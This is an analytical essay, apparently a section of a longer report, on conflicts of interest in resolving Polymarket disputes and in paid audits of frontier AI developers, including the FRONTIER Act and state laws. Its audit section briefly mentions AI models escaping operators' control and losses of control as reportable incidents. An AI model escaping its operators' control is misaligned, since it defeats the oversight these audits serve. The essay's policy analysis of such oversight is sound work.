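A Polymarket dispute in mid-2025 was mostly about the meaning of the word "suit". Traders had bet on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear one before July, and he appeared in an outfit that divided opinion. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the first answer, on 1 July, was yes, and that it changed to no after nine days of disputes. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

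UMA had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, so voters could have chosen "No" simply to be consistent. Critics suspected large token holders of voting for their own bets and pointed out that UMA's tokens were worth only $95 million, while the market's trading volume was $242 million. That comparison exaggerates the danger, because volume counts the same share each time someone sells it. More than 57% of the trading happened in the last six days, when people were largely betting on how UMA would rule. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation.

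In December 2025, UMA ruled that the Trump administration had declassified UFO files that year. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* looked for the files and found only images from 2022 that the Pentagon had recently added to a web page. It found no White House order and no consensus of credible reporting, which the rules accepted as an alternative. If that search was thorough, the verdict was probably wrong, though voters may have counted the Pentagon's images as a declassification.

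The evidence for self-interest is weaker than the headline suggests. About ten hours before the final result, one trader spent $615,000 on "Yes" shares at 99.8 cents each, for a profit of about $1,230. This shows that the trader was confident of the verdict, but anyone planning to force a "Yes" would have made far more by buying earlier, when the shares were cheaper.

The fourth dispute concerned Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin. In one market, traders bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) explains that "Yes" traders relied on the date of the sale, while "No" traders relied on the date of its disclosure. Versions of the market with later deadlines paid out on "Yes" without a dispute.

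On 1 June, Polymarket added a note to the market that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The vote ended two days later with 98.6% of voting power for "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Liu and colleagues cite a July 2026 news report that traders had sued Polymarket over the ruling.

The question asked about a sale, so "Yes" seems the more natural reading. But once Polymarket had published its note, voters could expect others to follow it, and could expect to lose tokens if they voted differently. The near-unanimous vote for "No" is therefore not good evidence that the verdict was bought, nor does it show that nearly everyone independently thought "No" was right.

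### The platform's influence on the vote

Polymarket published a statement similar to its Strategy note at the end of March 2026, saying there was no consensus of credible reporting that Trump and Xi had spoken. Devor reports that dozens of UMA voters then switched their votes, and the market resolved to "No". In both cases the voters appear to have followed the company that runs the market, although UMA describes its system as decentralised.

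Clearer rules can reduce disputes if they come early enough. Nechepurenko found that question creators had issued 1,549 clarifications by November 2025. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer but after Polymarket had set up the market, so people could already have placed bets. A clarification issued after the event is much harder to defend, because it can decide who wins, and the people it hurts can no longer bet differently.

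Polymarket can also reject a verdict, though it seldom does. According to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA’s resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*, Polymarket said in 2024 that UMA had ruled wrongly on whether Barron Trump was involved in a digital token. Devor says Polymarket once refunded traders after disagreeing with a vote. The Defiant's report on the Strategy market says that Polymarket cannot override UMA, but Nechepurenko found functions in Polymarket's software that let administrators pause, reset or manually settle a market. The records show only ten administrative actions among 185,550 questions, and some of those may not have been settlements.

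A company that settles its own markets is at least clearly responsible for the result. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, works this way, and told Barron's that it tries to prevent disputes by writing careful contracts. Polymarket's separate American platform does not use UMA either. A company's staff could still have conflicts of interest, but the company can forbid them from betting and dismiss those who do. It is much harder to enforce such a rule on anonymous token holders.

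Careful wording cannot always prevent disputes when the event itself is unclear. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was disputed because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

### A list of approved proposers

By November 2025, many Polymarket questions ran on a newer version of UMA's system, which can be set for each question to accept proposed answers from anyone or only from addresses on an approved list. The list does not restrict voting, and Devor reports that anyone with UMA tokens could still vote on Polymarket's international markets in May 2026.

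Experienced proposers should make fewer premature proposals, and Nechepurenko's figures are encouraging. Under the version of Polymarket's software that uses this system, people challenged 144 of 55,132 first proposals, or 0.26%, compared with 0.8% and 2.6% under two earlier versions. But each version handled different questions at different times, and the approved list may not have applied to every question under the newest one. Even with the reform, voters with bets still decide the questions that remain in dispute.

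Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, admitted in March 2026 that the dispute process was "messy" and said improvements were coming. In October, *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reported that the company was testing new software with "modular oracles", which could in principle let different markets settle questions in different ways.

### Paying for attention and punishing false votes

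Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but making corruption more expensive. Their system would require enough stake behind each disputed market to cover what an attacker could gain. If controlling the vote takes 65% of the stake and a false verdict could earn $650,000, voters would have to commit at least $1 million in total. Anyone who thought the result was wrong could put down a deposit to have a trusted reviewer examine it. Voters who had supported a false answer would then lose their stake even if they were in the majority, whereas UMA punishes only the minority.

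The system would also pay voters to read the evidence. Liu and colleagues used past markets and UMA stakes to simulate how large the rewards would need to be. If checking a question took about 20 minutes at $12 an hour, a total reward of about $480 or less would be enough for 99% of the markets that the available stake could secure, and one forfeited $750 deposit would cover it. The result weakens Scout's argument that only people with bets will do the research, though 20 minutes may be too little for a difficult dispute.

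Nobody has tested this system with real money. It depends on an honest reviewer and assumes that every question has a correct answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that punishing "incorrect" votes makes little sense if the rules support more than one reading, and give the Zelensky and Strategy markets as examples. Their reviewer could have corrected the vote on the mineral deal, but would have had to choose an interpretation in those two cases, much as UMA's voters did.

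AI models could do some of the checking more cheaply. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which web searches by AI agents cost between a few cents and about $0.20 per task. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* adopts UMA's division of work, using cheap automation for routine questions and human judgement for disputed ones. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) studies language models on Polymarket disputes that UMA has already settled.

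A model has no betting account, but the person who chooses it or writes its instructions may have one. Past disputes are also an unreliable answer key for testing models. If researchers counted a model as correct whenever it agreed with UMA, a model that correctly found that there was no mineral deal in March 2025 would score lower than one that had learned to predict the votes of large token holders.

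## The market for auditors of frontier AI

An AI developer can gain by choosing who assesses its models, much as a trader can gain by influencing who settles a bet. Regulators, customers and insurers want to know whether a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operators' control, but few can test this themselves. A favourable report helps the developer sell the model, and an unfavourable one may delay its release.

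Illinois, California and Connecticut have passed laws on outside audits of AI, and Congress is considering a bill. Most of these rules let the developer choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that distorted audits of polluting plants in Gujarat. The evidence that it also distorts AI audits is still mostly by analogy.

### Who examines developers now

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models at public expense, and non-profit groups such as METR run their own evaluations. Commercial auditing is newer. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) finds that established accounting firms have begun to offer "AI audits", alongside small newcomers that often specialise in one technical question or one law.

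Outside auditors can see little without the developer's help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually negotiate each contract separately, and the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

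An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. Suppose a charity pays for all of an evaluator's work, but only the developer can let the evaluator test a model before release. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be invited back, much as a Gujarat auditor who wrote a harsh audit could lose next year's fee. A government institute with no legal right of access depends on developers in the same way.

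Fees would add to the pressure on evaluators, because many of them are small. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their current funding brittle and warns that they could easily become financially dependent on the companies whose products they test.

Developers' control over publication can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and four find a serious problem. If developers block three of those four, the public sees seven reports and only one (14%) describes a serious problem, although the true share is 40%. Outsiders have no records they could use to estimate how often this happens. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

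Four proposed "assurance levels" describe how far readers can trust an audit of a frontier AI company. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Today, even auditors with no conflict of interest would have to rely on much of what the company tells them.

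### Private tests and public rankings

Many buyers learn about a model's quality from public rankings. In 2025, critics of LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, objected that some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best result.

A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score can inflate that score without anyone casting a false vote. Suppose chance moves each version's score up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer tests ten equally good versions, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average. A rival of the same quality that tests one version gets no such advantage. Collecting new votes on the published version would remove the inflation, and so would publishing all ten scores.

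A ranking site that earns money from developers has a reason to allow private tests, because developers like them. But private tests also have legitimate uses, such as finding faults before release, so allowing them doesn't by itself show that anyone paid for a higher ranking.

Developers also pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws in their systems. Like the ERROR project's bounties, these reward bad news, but a developer that runs its own scheme can decide what counts as a flaw, how much to pay for it and whether the finder may talk about it. A finder who hopes for more bounties may agree to stay silent. Bounties can therefore help a developer fix its model without the public learning much about how safe the model is.

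These cases show how access and selective publication can distort what outsiders learn, but they do not measure bias in safety audits. Measuring that bias would require back-checks like those in Gujarat.

### Licensed private verifiers

Many current proposals build on what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets. *Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Clark, applies the idea to AI. In such a market, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to check for them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these bodies, often called independent verification organisations.

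Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers could hire experts faster and compete to improve their methods. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the federal bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, adds that the government can revoke a licence if a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

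Freedman and Hadfield (Fortune, 2026) point out that most expertise in frontier AI safety is now inside the companies that build the models. They expect independent verification to become a separate profession, as financial auditing did. At first, though, many auditors would probably come from the developers they examine, and some would hope to return.

Competition pushes verifiers to offer whatever the buyer wants. A developer may want a verifier that finds faults quickly, but it may also want one that rarely finds any. Fathom partly concedes this in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It argues for compulsory verification where the risks are catastrophic, and says that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally. It leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many.

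The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee in September. The bill has two kinds of outside review:

- *A compliance audit.* A "large" developer must hire an outsider every year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The category covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
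- *Licensed verification.* A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

In the compliance audit, the auditor and the audited company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to later regulations, which must cover the verifiers' sources of funding. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on how independent the verifiers are.

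Developers would have less control over what verifiers report than they have now. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The developer would publish a version with sensitive passages redacted, and the government could review the redactions. A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Developers that broke the verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

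A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to carry too much risk, unless it can show that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but also a reason to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations covering every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports hard for anyone else to use.

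The bill does not assign verifiers to developers. Its section on verification also doesn't set a minimum term or stop a developer from replacing a verifier whose reports it dislikes, though the regulations could do either.

Connecticut plans a small pilot of licensed verifiers. Its governor signed the law in May 2026, and the pilot begins in July 2027, according to BABL AI (2026), which sells AI audits. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), written before the bill passed, says the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers and a separate institute must evaluate the programme.

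### State laws and voluntary promises

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. It covers frontier developers whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They must have an annual audit from January 2028. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even the higher figure is less than 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

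Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must hire the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer except its fee, which cannot depend on the findings.

The federal bill could displace the Illinois law before the first audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on auditing frontier developers for catastrophic risk, and names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

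The governor approved California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the same date and chapter. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, announced the signing on his official state senate page in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* incorrectly says that the bill failed.

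The confusion may have arisen because the bill changed so much. Under an earlier version, if an approved private body had certified a developer's model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final version drops this presumption. An audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case, and developers do not have to hire a verifier.

California's law requires a state agency to write criteria for approving verifiers by January 2028. Verifiers may accept "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But market rates can be too low to fund a proper audit, as they were in Gujarat. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies, so developers will help shape the standards.

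A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, KION reports. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. This prevents one conflict of interest, but an auditor can still take a job with the company after the audit ends.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this.

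Embedded evaluators should see much more than visiting evaluators do, and could notice a problem before the developer has prepared an explanation. But working every day with the people they judge could make them less impartial. In Griffin and Tang's study of credit ratings, the team further from the business side was more accurate. The risk would be smaller if another organisation paid the evaluators and decided how long they stayed, and if they could publish without the developer's consent.

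The main laws and proposals compare as follows:

| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who chooses and pays the examiner? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if large enough | The developer; the largest must also hire a licensed verifier | Before a House committee in September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
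| California SB 813 | No | The company that wants an assessment | Law; criteria due by 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | No, though certification may help in court | Typically the developer, from up to five approved bodies | Law; pilot begins in 2027 |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Yes | An insurer judges the risk and the developer pays a premium | Proposal |

### Insurance in place of certification

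The Institute for Law and AI accepts much of the argument for private oversight but thinks developers should not choose and pay the bodies that certify them. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Developers would pay the insurer too, but an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the damage.

Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of harm. If the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, it expects to pay out $10 million a year. If the true chance is 3%, the expected payout is $30 million, so judging the developer too leniently costs the insurer an average of $20 million a year. A certifier that makes the same mistake may lose nothing. The insurer also has a reason to demand better safety measures, or to offer a lower premium to a developer that adopts them.

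The policy's maximum payout limits the incentive, so if it is $100 million, the same mistake costs $2 million a year. The delay before a claim also weakens the incentive. Even at a 3% annual risk, there is an 86% chance of no claim in five years, so a manager who earns a bonus on each year's profit could underprice the policy and probably collect all five bonuses.

Many insurers do not want to cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". If insurance is compulsory and nobody will sell it, the requirement amounts to a ban on frontier development, which some people might welcome but which is a different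 policy from making developers insure their risks.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies a more basic obstacle, insurers' lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It recommends creating a national incident database and preparing a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents, for catastrophic losses that private insurers could not absorb. A backstop would make cover easier to sell, but it would leave taxpayers with the worst losses, which insurers most need a reason to prevent.

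The government could provide the cover that insurers are reluctant to offer. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme under which developers pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. Independent experts would model the risks and carry out safety research. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used, which is easy to measure. But to the extent that the fee depends only on computing power, it does not reward developers for taking more care.

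Some of the advocates also have an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Another Institute for Law and AI article argues that the way AI insurance develops will do much to determine the industry's safety. Its author discloses working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risk. Brundage and colleagues list their co-author Trout as working there too. Other co-authors work for groups that evaluate AI systems and would gain from compulsory audits.

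Insurance may not replace verifiers. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers cannot cover catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted third party to assess it, and CSIS wants governments to license verifiers for a similar reason. Insurance and verification could be combined if the insurer hired the verifier. The insurer would want accurate information for its own use, so it would have good reason to dismiss a verifier who judged the developer too favourably.

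### How closely AI audits resemble other party-paid audits

The evidence that payment by an interested party distorts reviewers' judgements comes mainly from pollution audits, credit ratings and expert testimony. How much of it applies to frontier AI depends on whether the same conditions hold there.

*The developer chooses alone.* This condition is almost fully met. The Illinois law, the California law and the federal bill all let the developer choose its auditor, and none of them assigns auditors at random. The bans on pay that depends on the result are sensible but address only the crudest form of the problem. Gujarat's auditors also received flat fees, but they still had a reason to please their clients because they wanted to be hired again.

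Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and impose waiting periods on people moving between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Disclosure helps readers allow for bias in a report, but it doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the client.

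*Each verifier has few clients.* Langenbucher notes that concern for reputation can fail to keep an auditor honest when one client's fees outweigh it. In frontier AI, a verifier may have only one or two large clients. Suppose every client brings the same profit and an adverse report lowers the chance that a client stays by 40 percentage points. A false report puts the verifier's licence at risk, and with it the profit from all its clients. The licence then deters a false report only if the chance of losing it is at least this high:

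| Number of clients | Chance of losing the licence needed to deter a false report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 10 | 4% |

A verifier with a single client would therefore need to face a high risk of exposure. Giving all the work to one licensed body would spread its income across more clients and leave developers with no other verifier to hire, but it would also end the competition that supporters of regulatory markets count on.

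*Few people repeat the work.* The federal bill would let the government order extra assessments to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, but it sets no minimum number of these back-checks and does not require a different verifier to do them. Gujarat's reform included both requirements.

A second team could easily repeat some AI findings, for example by running the same test for dangerous knowledge on a saved copy of the model. The bill's main standard is much harder to check, because a verifier must judge whether safety measures are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about that, so a mismatch between their judgements would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than a mismatch between two pollution readings. Back-checks would work best if verifiers reported their measurements separately from their overall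 judgement.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want developers, charities, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of how good the audits are.

*False reports are exposed late or never.* The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such events should be rare even at a careless developer, and a system cannot cause one if a verifier's report keeps it off the market. Suppose a developer with inadequate safeguards has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe while its verifier is still in business, and only a catastrophe would expose the false report. By the reasoning behind the table, the verifier would need 20 clients before the threat to its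 licence made honesty more profitable. The bill's top category probably contains fewer than 20 developers, so back-checks would be needed as well.

Smaller failures could reveal verifiers' mistakes sooner. The bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including model thefts and losses of control that harm nobody. A verifier who learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must say so within seven days. Over several years, these reports could show which verifiers tend to miss problems, whereas back-checks in pollution auditing can do this within weeks.

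*Verifiers face little liability for their mistakes.* The federal bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the rules cannot be guilty of such misconduct.

Without this protection, few firms might enter the market, because a claim for $1 billion would bankrupt most verifiers. But it also makes losing the licence the main penalty for careless work that breaks no other rule. Brundage and colleagues prefer narrower legal protection that auditors would keep only if they followed established good practice.

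Some scholars of financial auditing would hold auditors liable only for negligence, while others would make them pay for any failure, usually up to a cap. Langenbucher argues against applying the stricter rule to AI, where the standards are still changing. She would rely more on accreditation and independence rules like those the EU applies to the private bodies that certify products, and on a committee inside the developer to deal with the auditor. Auditors would also publish their general methods and a short certificate or score for each client.

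AI developers have more reason to pay for honest testing than the polluting plants in Gujarat did. A plant gained little from knowing its true readings, but a developer could suffer badly if its model escaped control or helped a criminal. This doesn't give the developer a reason to publish the results, however. It can test a model rigorously in private and still hire a lenient verifier for the public certificate.

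Connecticut's pilot could provide some direct evidence, because the state has to evaluate it. The department could assign some companies to verifiers at random, let others choose their own, and have a second team repeat a sample of the assessments from each group. The evaluators could then compare the two groups much as Duflo and colleagues did, though with at most five verifiers they could probably detect only a large difference.
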